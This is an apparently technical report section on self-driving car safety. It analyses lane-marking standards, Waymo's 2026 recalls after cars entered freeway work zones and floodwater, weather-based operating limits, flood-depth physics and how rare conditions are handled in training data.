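The rule also leaves large gaps. Road agencies had until 6 September 2026 to adopt a method for maintaining the minimum values, but FHWA set no deadline for replacing lines that fall short. Agencies may exclude roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, and they still comply if a line loses its reflectivity during snow clearance, as long as they restore it within a reasonable time.

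European law is broader but less specific. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* (2019) requires member states to pay attention to how easily both drivers and driver assistance systems can read road markings. It allows the European Union to set common specifications but does not require it to. In their study for the European Commission, Babic and colleagues found that the quality, dimensions and design of markings differ between member states. Their cost-benefit analysis tentatively favoured common specifications, though they called the size of the effect "highly disputable". They concluded that markings good enough for people are generally sufficient up to Level 2, where a driver supervises, but that higher levels would require changes to maintenance and perhaps to the roads.

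Vehicles that can do without paint would avoid that dependence, but they cost more. If the extra equipment added $200 to each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold in the US every year, the total would be about $3.2 billion, a hundred times the annual cost of the FHWA rule. This comparison assigns the full cost to lane keeping, although lidar and maps also help vehicles detect obstacles and plan routes. Using them for lane keeping adds little to the cost of a robotaxi that already has both, apart from keeping the map up to date.

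Better paint is the stronger option for wet nights. It helps every driver, including those in old cars, and the Austrian test gives some evidence that structured lines can greatly help a camera. But no paint is visible under snow, and many minor roads have no lines. A company that wants to drive in those conditions without a supervising driver has to build vehicles that don't depend on paint.

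## Handling road works that contradict the map and the painted lines

A self-driving car can drive into a closed lane at road works even if it knows its exact position and detects every painted line. A crew that closes a lane for one night usually leaves the painted lines in place, and the car's stored map still shows the lane as open. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes such sudden mismatches between map and road as a particular difficulty for driverless cars.

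Longer jobs often have temporary lines as well. Unlike German crews, US crews normally use the same colours for these as for permanent lines, so the colour doesn't show which line applies. If the old line is still there, a lane detector may correctly find both but give the planner no way to choose between them.

Cones are also difficult because a closed lane is mostly empty space. On a US motorway with a 65 mph limit, federal guidance allows cones beside a closed lane to stand about 40 m apart, enough room for eight cars end to end. A planner that treats each cone as an obstacle and the space between them as free road will find many paths into the closed lane.

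A worker can also wave traffic across a solid line. This changes the rules for only a few seconds, so a stored map could not include it.

### From a few cones to a closed lane

The system first has to detect that the road has changed. A typical freeway cone is about 70 cm tall. At 100 m, a lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart spaces its points 17 cm apart, so only a handful land on the cone. At 65 mph (105 km/h), the car covers those 100 m in 3.4 seconds. Warning signs stand much further back and give earlier notice, provided the software reads them and applies them to the right lane.

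A single cone may have fallen off a lorry, so the software needs to look for a pattern, such as a row slanting across the lane, and join neighbouring cones into a boundary that the car must not cross. It also needs a limit on how far apart two joined cones can be. A limit of 50 m works for cones spaced 40 m apart, but one flattened cone leaves an 80 m hole in the boundary. A limit of 90 m would close that hole, but the software might then draw a boundary across an exit that the crew has left open.

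Next, the system has to decide which cue to follow. Averaging them works for small differences in lane position, but not when the map shows an open lane and the cones mark a closed one. A workable order of precedence is people directing traffic, then temporary signs, cones and barriers, then temporary lines, then permanent lines, and the stored map last. But under a strict order, a false detection can override correct cues ranked below it. For example, the car could stop on a fast road because it mistook a worker's wave to a colleague for a signal.

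Once the system determines that the lane is closed, it marks the area behind the cones as undrivable, works out a new lane from the cones and the remaining lines, and checks that the car fits. It can send the location to the rest of the fleet, so that other cars change lanes early or take another route. Road authorities know about planned closures in advance, so the operator can add these before the first car arrives. But crews start late and move cones, so the system shouldn't take the lack of a report as evidence that a lane is open.

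Some cars will still enter the work zone by mistake. The car should then slow down a lot, since there may be workers or machines anywhere in the lane. But a car that has slowed to 20 km/h must speed up before steering back between the cones into traffic doing 100 km/h. At a brisk 3 m/s², that takes about 120 m, and the only place to accelerate is the work zone. The car may have to stop and ask remote staff for help. Infobae cautions that remote help is not always enough for sudden changes on fast roads. A car still travelling at 65 mph covers 290 m in the 10 seconds a person might need to understand the scene.

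### The spring entries and the June recall

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The following spring, its cars drove into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times. Waymo listed these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). US manufacturers file such reports to describe a safety defect and its remedy.

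The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones the authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo also mentions "other events" without describing them, so the total may be higher than 13.

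Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told CBS News that the car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance. It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it is consistent with Waymo's description of cars that may "drive at speed" in work zones.

Waymo again stopped freeway driving, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns these vehicles and fixed them with a software update.

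Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in its original filing of 17 June, but the amended version published by NHTSA, dated 2 July, is more specific. According to Waymo, the new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, slows the car when it may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also introduced procedures to identify planned work zones and made more remote assistance available after a car wrongly enters one. It started the update on 16 June and had installed it on every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

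Waymo wrote that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but the filing doesn't specify.

### Two causes that look the same from outside

Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, but wrote in its description of the defect that vehicles entered work zones because the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

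A simplified planner shows why it is hard to tell these apart. Suppose the planner adds up penalties for each possible path and picks the lowest total. In the open lane, a lorry is merging close ahead, which costs 5 points. The alternative is to pass between the cones into an empty lane, at a cost of

$$w \times p$$

where $p$ is the probability, according to the perception software, that the lane is closed, and $w$ is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. The numbers here are invented, since Waymo has not published how its planner weighs hazards.

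| Case | $w$ | $p$ | Cost of the closed lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | Stays behind the lorry |
| Work zone not recognised | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | Enters the closed lane |
| Wrong priorities | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | Enters the closed lane |

The car makes the same manoeuvre in the last two cases, but they need different remedies. More training images of work zones would raise $p$ and could solve the recognition problem. They wouldn't correct wrong priorities, because even at $p = 1$ the penalty for using the closed lane would be only 4 points, and the planner would still choose it.

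Slade's account fits the explanation based on other hazards slightly better. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where several lanes merged. But a confusing merge could also make the cones harder to recognise. Waymo could settle the question for each entry into a closed lane by replaying the recording with that lane correctly marked as closed. If the planner still chose the lane, its priorities would be wrong.

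### The autumn entries and California's order

The problem came back within four months of the July return. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that phrase from the November filing and calls the change a software update, while Infobae describes it as a change to the conditions in which the cars may operate. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

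These last three are probably the cars that entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates the entries to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places them in the previous week, which fits the 9th. The date matters because Waymo had not yet made its change on the 5th.

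On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. The order, which has no end date, cites the Burlingame entries and a car that tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway driving in its other markets.

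On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, so the newer hardware has evidently not removed the problem. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy and is keeping the cars off freeways for now, much as it restricted them after its flood recall in May.

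| Known entries in 2026 | What Waymo then changed | Next known entries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Measures to improve awareness of closures and the response to them | 18 May |
| 7 in the Bay Area, 18 May | New software, handling of planned work zones, more remote assistance | Between 1 October and 6 November |
| 8 between 1 October and 6 November | Less exposure to closed lanes | 9 November |
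| 3 on 9 November | No driverless freeway driving | – |

### Why the fixes did not hold

Waymo had said that its May restriction on freeway driving would last until it had identified and addressed the root causes. By sending the cars back to freeways, it implied that the new software had passed its checks. Faulty installation probably doesn't explain what followed, because every car capable of driverless operation had the update by the end of June.

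The system may have had too few examples to learn from. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles by February, but it had opened freeway rides only three months earlier, so freeway work zones were probably a small part of that total. The 24 known entries also provide less information than 24 independent cases would, because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. If the seven cars on 18 May all met the same closure, they recorded the same layout seven times. But a shortage of examples would be easier to correct here than for most rare conditions, because road works are routine on freeways and a company can seek them out or hire a crew to set out cones on a closed track.

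Wrong priorities would explain why extra examples might not have been enough. Waymo said in July that it had corrected the priorities, but it may have done so only for situations like those in May. In the phrase that Wilkins links to the November filing, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The phrase puts more emphasis on recognition and doesn't mention other hazards, but it is too short to show that the planning problem was gone.

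The tests may also have been too narrow. If the updated software still failed at one closure in 1,000, it would get through a test of 300 different closures without a failure about three times out of four. If the fleet then encountered 100 closures a day, a car would enter a closed lane every ten days on average. The test would be even more likely to miss the fault if it mostly repeated the layouts from April and May. Waymo didn't describe the tests in its filings on the June recall, so nobody outside the company can judge how likely this is.

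A similar problem has come up with school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Two unrelated fixes that didn't work make it more plausible that the company's tests are part of the problem, though they don't prove it.

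It is also possible that the June update helped a great deal. The 13 spring entries span 38 days and the 11 autumn entries span 40, but Waymo was expanding in between and added freeway rides in Austin in September. If the cars passed five times as many closures in autumn, their failure rate would have fallen by more than 80%. The filings don't include freeway mileage or the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so they show that the failure recurred but not whether it became rarer.

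### Waymo's reply

Waymo says the closed-lane entries covered by the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and Potter reports that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support, citing the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

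This record is relevant to the overall safety of Waymo's cars, but it combines all the places where they drive. Work zones make up a tiny share of those miles, so a car could be very dangerous in them without changing the average much. The lack of collisions is only somewhat reassuring, because even if one entry in ten led to a collision, 11 entries in a row would pass without one about 31% of the time. The word "isolated" is also hard to reconcile with groups of five, seven and three cars on single days.

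To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads toward traffic cones.

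## Deciding when not to drive: flooded roads and weather limits

If a car handles a condition badly, its operator can keep it away from that condition, as Waymo did when it took its cars off the freeways. Companies deal with much severe weather the same way. They can easily exclude flooded roads from a car's operational design domain, but it is hard to know whether a particular street is flooded at a given moment.

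### From a written limit to a rule

A usable rule needs something to measure, a limit, and an action to take when the limit is reached. Some limits follow from stopping distances. If fog or rain cuts a car's detection range to 30 m on wet asphalt with μ = 0.5, the car has to slow to about 33 mph to be able to stop within that range, allowing half a second before it starts braking. On a road where other traffic is moving at 50 mph, that may be slow enough to cause a crash, so the operator might prefer to keep the car off that road.

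Weather limits also depend on one another. A 90 km/h gust pushes a boxy vehicle sideways with a force of roughly 3,000 newtons, assuming 8 m² of side area. For a two-tonne vehicle, that is about a fifth of the available grip on a dry road (μ = 0.8) but about three quarters on snow (μ = 0.2). A single wind limit would therefore be needlessly strict on dry roads or too lax on snow.

Snow is hard to reduce to one number, because a street that got ten centimetres may since have been ploughed or turned to ice. Categories of road state, like those Waymo uses for winter, are more practical. Waymo (2022) also uses weather data from its cars' sensors to inform its operating limits.

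The rules below are invented, but they show what such limits could look like.

| Condition | Possible source of the reading | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Most distant lane line or post the car detects | Below 30 m, avoid roads with limits above 30 mph |
| Rain | Weather radar, gauges, cars on the road | Above 20 mm an hour, close underpasses and low crossings |
| Snow | Cars on the road, plough reports | Use ploughed streets, avoid icy ones |
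| Wind | Weather stations | Close bridges at gusts of 80 km/h, or 50 km/h if icy |
| Flooding | Official flash flood warning | Accept no new trips and park the fleet |

An operator can enforce these rules in the car, in the map or across the fleet. A car can compare its own readings with the limits. In the map, a route planner gives each road segment a weight, and a closed segment gets an infinite weight so that no route uses it. The operator can limit the closure to times when it is raining. But if an underpass is the only way into a neighbourhood, closing it cuts off the service to everyone who lives there.

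Pausing service across a city takes time. If a trip lasts 20 minutes and the drive back to the depot another 20, the operator needs about 40 minutes' notice to clear its cars from the streets. Forecasts therefore matter, even though they are less certain than rain gauge readings. Live reports from the fleet can reveal details that a forecast misses, such as one flooded junction, but only after a car has reached it.

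The condition for resuming service should be stricter than the one for pausing it, or service would switch on and off whenever the rain hovered around the limit. During a storm in November 2026, Waymo's app told San Francisco riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

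### The car in Salado Creek

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its system detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed and kept going, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

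Waymo restricted its cars further the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that on higher-speed roads a car may slow but not stop when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems.

The interim remedy barred the cars from more of the conditions in which they might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to do this, and applied both to every affected vehicle on 20 April. According to the filing, the remedy changed where and when the cars could drive, but not how they responded to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

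Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, as it later did for work zones. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the behaviour to a decision system that "had no hard-stop condition" for water. That explanation is possible, but it is not in the filing. Software that could stop for water, but only when much more certain of the danger, would have behaved the same way.

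### How deep is too deep?

A few millimetres of water can make a fast car aquaplane, but deeper water can lift or push even a stationary one. A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car does. For a car of mass $m$ with floor area $A$ and ground clearance $h_0$, this happens at a depth of about

$$h = h_0 + \frac{m}{\rho A}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, 1,000 kg/m³. A 1,600 kg car with an 8 m² floor and 15 cm of clearance floats in about 35 cm of water, as long as the doors keep most of the water out.

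A current can move the car well before that. As the water rises, it takes weight off the tyres, which reduces their grip, and at the same time it pushes on a larger area of the car's side. The car starts to slide sideways when the current reaches

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\mu N}{\rho\, c_d\, B}}$$

where $N$ is the load still on the tyres, $B$ the area of the side under water, and $c_d$ a drag coefficient, about 1.2 for a shape like this. The table applies the formula to the same car, with a 4.5 m long body, 0.2 m² of submerged wheel and μ = 0.5.

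| Water depth | Weight still on the tyres | Current that moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 75% | 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) |
| 25 cm | 50% | 3.2 m/s (11 km/h) |
| 30 cm | 25% | 1.9 m/s (7 km/h) |
| 35 cm | 0% | Any |

These figures are rough and probably optimistic, because mud on the road lowers μ, and a moving car pushes up a wave in front of it and needs some of its grip for steering. Still, they agree fairly well with the common advice to American drivers that a foot (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars.

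The table also shows how accurate a depth estimate has to be. In this example, another 10 cm of water is enough to float a car that still has half its weight on the road. None of the usual sensors can measure the depth directly. Cameras and lidar detect little below the surface of muddy or reflective water, and radar waves barely penetrate water.

The car may be able to work out the water's depth from a map, because still water has a level surface. If the edge of the water is where the map puts the road at 12.40 m, and the lowest point of the dip is at 12.10 m, the water should be 30 cm deep at that point. But the boundary between shallow water and wet asphalt isn't easy to find, and on a road with a 2% slope, misplacing it by 5 m changes the estimate by 10 cm. The method also fails if the flood has carried away part of the road. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities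 after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents among the hazards that shallow-looking water can hide.

Other traffic is also a useful clue. If the water reaches halfway up the wheels of the car in front, the software can make a fair estimate of the depth in that lane. A lorry getting through is much weaker evidence that a car could, since a lorry is heavier and stands higher.

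### Setting the threshold for a stop

With depth this uncertain, the car has to act on a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 patch of water in 1,000 is impassable, and that a detector flags 99% of the impassable patches but also 5% of the rest. In 100,000 patches, the detector would miss 1 impassable patch and raise 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. As with warnings of a degraded view, most alarms would be false (about 98% in this example) because the danger is rare.

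If a fleet met 20,000 patches on a wet day and its cars stopped at every alarm, they would make about 1,000 stops, of which only 20 would be necessary. If the cars slowed down and carried on instead, they would drive into all 20 impassable patches.

Which policy is better depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $C_\text{stop}$ the cost of a needless stop and $C_\text{loss}$ the cost of entering impassable water. Stopping is cheaper on average when $p\,C_\text{loss}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_\text{stop}$, which means when

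$$p > \frac{C_\text{stop}}{C_\text{stop} + C_\text{loss}}$$

| Situation | Needless stop | Entering impassable water | Stop if $p$ exceeds | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty car, quiet street | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05% | Stop |
| Empty car, fast road | $3,000 | $100,000 | 2.9% | Continue |
| Passenger on board, fast road | $3,000 | $10 million | 0.03% | Stop |

On the quiet street, stopping is right even though 98% of the alarms are false. A needless stop is more dangerous on the fast road because a following driver might hit the stationary car. Similar reasoning could explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although Waymo hasn't confirmed it. The calculation for the empty car should also include more than the loss of the vehicle, since a drifting car can hit people or block a rescue.

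Slowing down makes sense if the car uses the time to look again. Suppose a closer look flags 95% of the impassable patches that set off the first alarm and 10% of the passable ones. A second alarm then raises the probability of impassable water from 2% to about 16%, and a clear second look lowers it to about 0.1%. The threshold for the empty car on the fast road is 2.9%, so it would stop after a second alarm and drive on after a clear look. If every car stopped only after two alarms, needless stops would fall from 4,995 to about 500 per 100,000 patches, but entries into impassable water would rise from 1 to about 6.

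Checking the road again as the car gets closer helps only if the errors in the two checks are fairly independent. A camera system that misclassifies muddy water as asphalt at 40 m may well do so again at 15 m. In San Antonio, the car had apparently detected the danger, but no later check stopped it in time.

The car should also consider the weather when it responds to an alarm, because an alarm is more likely to be correct during a flash flood than after a passing shower. If a flash flood makes 1 patch in 20 impassable instead of 1 in 1,000, about half of the same detector's alarms will be correct.

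### Atlanta, before the official alert

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo said that other vehicles were only "temporarily waylaid".

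Waymo said roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web goes too far in concluding that this left Waymo's weather monitoring with no signal to act on, because Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts are "just one of the inputs". A company with hundreds of sensor-equipped cars can notice intense rain without an alert. A rule tied to official warnings would have failed because there were none, but that doesn't explain why the other inputs weren't enough.

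One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in another Waymo that afternoon, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her car got stuck three times. First, it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where remote staff had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, which had more water, while other cars were getting through on the left, and staff had to reverse it again.

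If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, her car seems to have missed the water or underestimated it, unlike the San Antonio car, which detected water and slowed. A lower stopping threshold would have helped only if the detector had registered some sign of flooding. Waymo had also written its April restrictions for higher-speed roads, and some of these streets may have had lower speed limits.

Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since April, bringing the total to five cities, and AccuWeather also lists Nashville. Waymo paused in Dallas and Houston as a precaution before forecast storms, so there were fewer floods than paused cities. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week.

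### When the weather turns during a trip

Knudsen's ride also shows how difficult it is to end a trip safely. A car that can no longer continue should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that leaves as little danger as possible. In fog, the car might stop at the nearest lay-by. In a flood, the nearest stopping place may be lower than the road, so the software should check the place's height on the map and look for water there before turning in. Driving uphill for another kilometre may be safer than stopping at once.

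Stopping in the lane is the last resort. It keeps the car out of deeper water, but it blocks the traffic behind, including ambulances, and the passenger may not be able to get out safely. Knudsen first received a notification of an estimated 54-minute wait for roadside help, and a human driver collected her about 20 minutes after she spoke to a representative.

A storm can also stop many cars at once. The closest precedent is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that Saturday, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. InsideEVs quotes a Waymo blog post saying that a spike in these requests caused a backlog and added to congestion.

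The arithmetic for a flood would be similar. If 200 cars ask for help within a few minutes, and 10 staff need 2 minutes for each car, the queue takes 40 minutes to clear, and the water may rise in that time. The harm from a needless stop therefore grows with the number of cars that have already stopped, although the table above treats it as fixed.

During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, as it explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Staggering their return kept hundreds of cars from adding to the traffic at once. In a flood, the same procedure would need high, dry parking places, preferably chosen before the storm.

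### The return to service and the November storm

San Antonio waited longest for rides to resume, in September, after Waymo's cars had driven there for a few weeks without customers. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo had made its alerts react faster to changes such as heavy rain and had improved the software that detects floodwater and routes cars around it. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also lists floodwater detection among the updates. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October.

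By October, Waymo said it had fixed the flood problems, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether these fixes are the final remedy Waymo promised in the recall filing.

On 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, almost as much as the city normally gets in all of November. Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until after 11 am. By then several cars were in trouble, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

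The reports don't establish that this was a repeat of the April failure. Engadget describes the cars as "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, and the two possibilities have different causes. A car that stalls in deep water has failed to detect the danger or underestimated it, while one that stops at the edge may be applying a stricter threshold, as the recall seemed to call for, and blocking the street as a result. On Oak Street, a Waymo stopped in the shallower lane and held up the traffic there. Another was disabled in a flooded section of Bayshore Boulevard, which looks more like a failure to avoid deep water. Both kinds of error may have occurred in the same storm.

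Waymo resumed service the next day. When forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, it acted much earlier, announcing on Sunday that it would stop at 4 am on Monday. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists its reasons as forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. The previous Christmas, Waymo had suspended service in response to a flash flood warning issued that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

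| Pause | What prompted it | When cars returned to service |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area, 25 December 2025 | Official flash flood warning | Same day |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Cars in floodwater | September |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | Cars in floodwater | After a week |
| San Francisco Bay Area, 18 November 2026 | Flooded streets, after the fleet had been reduced | Next day |
| San Francisco Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | Forecasts, high tides and advisories | Gradually, as the weather improved, under Waymo's plan |

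### Restriction as a safety method

The strongest argument for restriction is its speed. Waymo changed the limits for all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio flood, but did not return to the city with better flood detection until September. Restriction also works without measuring the water's depth. Outsiders can check it more easily than a new detector, because they can see whether the cars are on the road.

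Pausing service depends on knowing about dangerous conditions in time. Suppose a city has five flood days a year, four of them with a warning beforehand, and 16 other days with warnings that turn out to be false alarms. An operator that pauses at every warning loses 20 days of service and still has cars on the streets during the fifth flood. Pausing in lighter rain might keep cars off the streets that day too, but the operator would lose many more days of service. The Next Web argues that a robotaxi service that can't operate in heavy rain isn't ready for cities where such rain is routine. This is a fair objection to frequent pauses, although AccuWeather reports that Waymo's cars can drive in heavy rain and that the company may pause service when the rain is intense or flash floods are possible.

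The 23 November pause also came at an awkward time, Thanksgiving week, when many people travel. But the city had asked residents to avoid unnecessary trips, and Waymo wrote in a blog post quoted by the Los Angeles Times that it was helping to keep routes clear for emergency crews. The pause is still a loss for someone who has to get to a hospital. Some riders will instead travel with human drivers, who also misjudge floodwater, so part of the risk moves to other vehicles.

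Companies also restrict their services by choosing where to launch. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that milder weather may have contributed to Waymo's expansion to San Antonio. The city gets little snow, but flooding put a Waymo car in a creek within two months of the service's launch there.

Weather restrictions can reduce how often a car meets a flood, but the car still needs its own detector and a threshold low enough to make it stop. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which can flood a street on a dry day without warning. Keeping cars away from storms also makes the detector harder to improve, because parked cars record no floodwater. Developers then have to get examples by flooding a test track, sending out cars with trained specialists or generating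 scenes artificially.

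## Collecting real driving data, and how much more of it helps

Developers improve a driving system mainly by recording real driving, picking out the situations it handles badly and retraining the software on them. This process can fail for a rare road condition at several points. The fleet may never encounter the condition, or a car may encounter it and not save the recording. Even if a few examples reach the training set, the network may learn little from them because they are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones.

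### From the road to the training set

A single 17-million-pixel camera that takes ten pictures a second produces about 500 megabytes of data per second before compression, so a fleet can't keep everything. Software in the car saves a clip when a trigger fires, for example when the car brakes hard, a wheel slips, a supervising driver takes over or the camera and lidar give conflicting readings. A trigger works only if the software detects something unusual, so a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane because it hasn't detected the cones may save nothing.

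Developers also search the recordings they already have. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted clips from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto into 23 scenario types, using information about the route, fixed features such as lane markings, the movements of other road users and the car's own motion. A similar search for ice could look for temperatures near freezing together with slight wheel slip. For scenes that are hard to describe this way, a neural network can turn each clip into a list of numbers, and software can find clips whose numbers are close to those of a known example.

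The clips then need labels. An end-to-end system learns from the path a human driver took, so recordings of ordinary driving already contain the label. Labelling a clip with the road's friction, or with the position of a line buried under snow, takes extra equipment or work.

After retraining a model, engineers have to check for regressions, which are conditions the new version handles worse than the old one. Suppose snow appears in 1 scene in 2,000 and rain in 1 in 10. An update that cuts the failure rate in snow from 20% to 10% prevents 5 failures per 100,000 scenes. If it also raises the failure rate in rain from 1% to 1.1%, it adds 10 over the same number of scenes.

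### Rebalancing the data

By October 2025, Waymo had collected far fewer snowy miles, in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, than its total of more than 100 million autonomous miles. If we assume roughly 50,000 snowy miles, there was about 1 for every 2,000 autonomous miles. Networks learn from small batches of examples. If a training set had the same proportions, only about one in four random batches of 500 examples would include a snowy one.

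Developers can rebalance the data by using rare examples more often in training. To raise snow from 1 example in 2,000 to 1 in 20, the software has to use each snowy example about 100 times as often as an ordinary one. This gives snow more influence on the network but doesn't add any new snowy examples, and the network may memorise the streets in the recordings.

Rebalancing also distorts the network's probabilities. Suppose ice covers 1 in 1,000 real roads but 1 in 10 in the training set. The network's odds of ice are then about 111 times too high, so when it outputs a 50% chance of ice, the true chance is about 0.9%. Engineers can correct this by dividing the odds by 111, but only if they know how common ice really is, which depends on the city and the month.

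There is a mathematical reason to concentrate on rare examples in spite of these drawbacks. In training, each example calls for a small change to the network's settings, and the software applies the average change over a batch. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, consider a case in which only a share $\rho$ of the examples contains useful information about danger, while the changes from all the others average out to zero. The others still add random noise. If $\sigma^2_\text{all}$ is the variance of the changes when the software uses every example, and $\sigma^2_\text{rare}$ the variance when it ignores the uninformative ones, then

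$$\sigma^2_\text{all} \geq \frac{\sigma^2_\text{rare}}{\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at one in a million, the noise variance is at least a million times as large. A network can therefore have examples of a rare danger in its training data and still fail to learn from them. The result assumes that ordinary examples lead to changes as large as dangerous ones do. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible early in training, so the benefit of filtering is probably smaller once the network drives well on ordinary roads.

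They also warn against training only on crashes, because the network needs near misses to learn how they differ from crashes. A flood detector, for example, needs recordings of shallow water that cars crossed safely. Without them, it might learn to stop for every puddle.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, propose training in stages, with rare events making up a larger share of the data at each stage. If each stage removed 90% of the ordinary examples and kept all the dangerous ones, six stages would raise the dangerous share from one in a million to about half. In practice, the early stages would discard some dangerous examples by mistake.

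### How many kinds of condition are missing

None of these methods helps with a condition the fleet has never recorded. If a condition occurs at random once every $M$ miles on average, the probability that a fleet has not met it after $m$ miles is

$$e^{-m/M}$$

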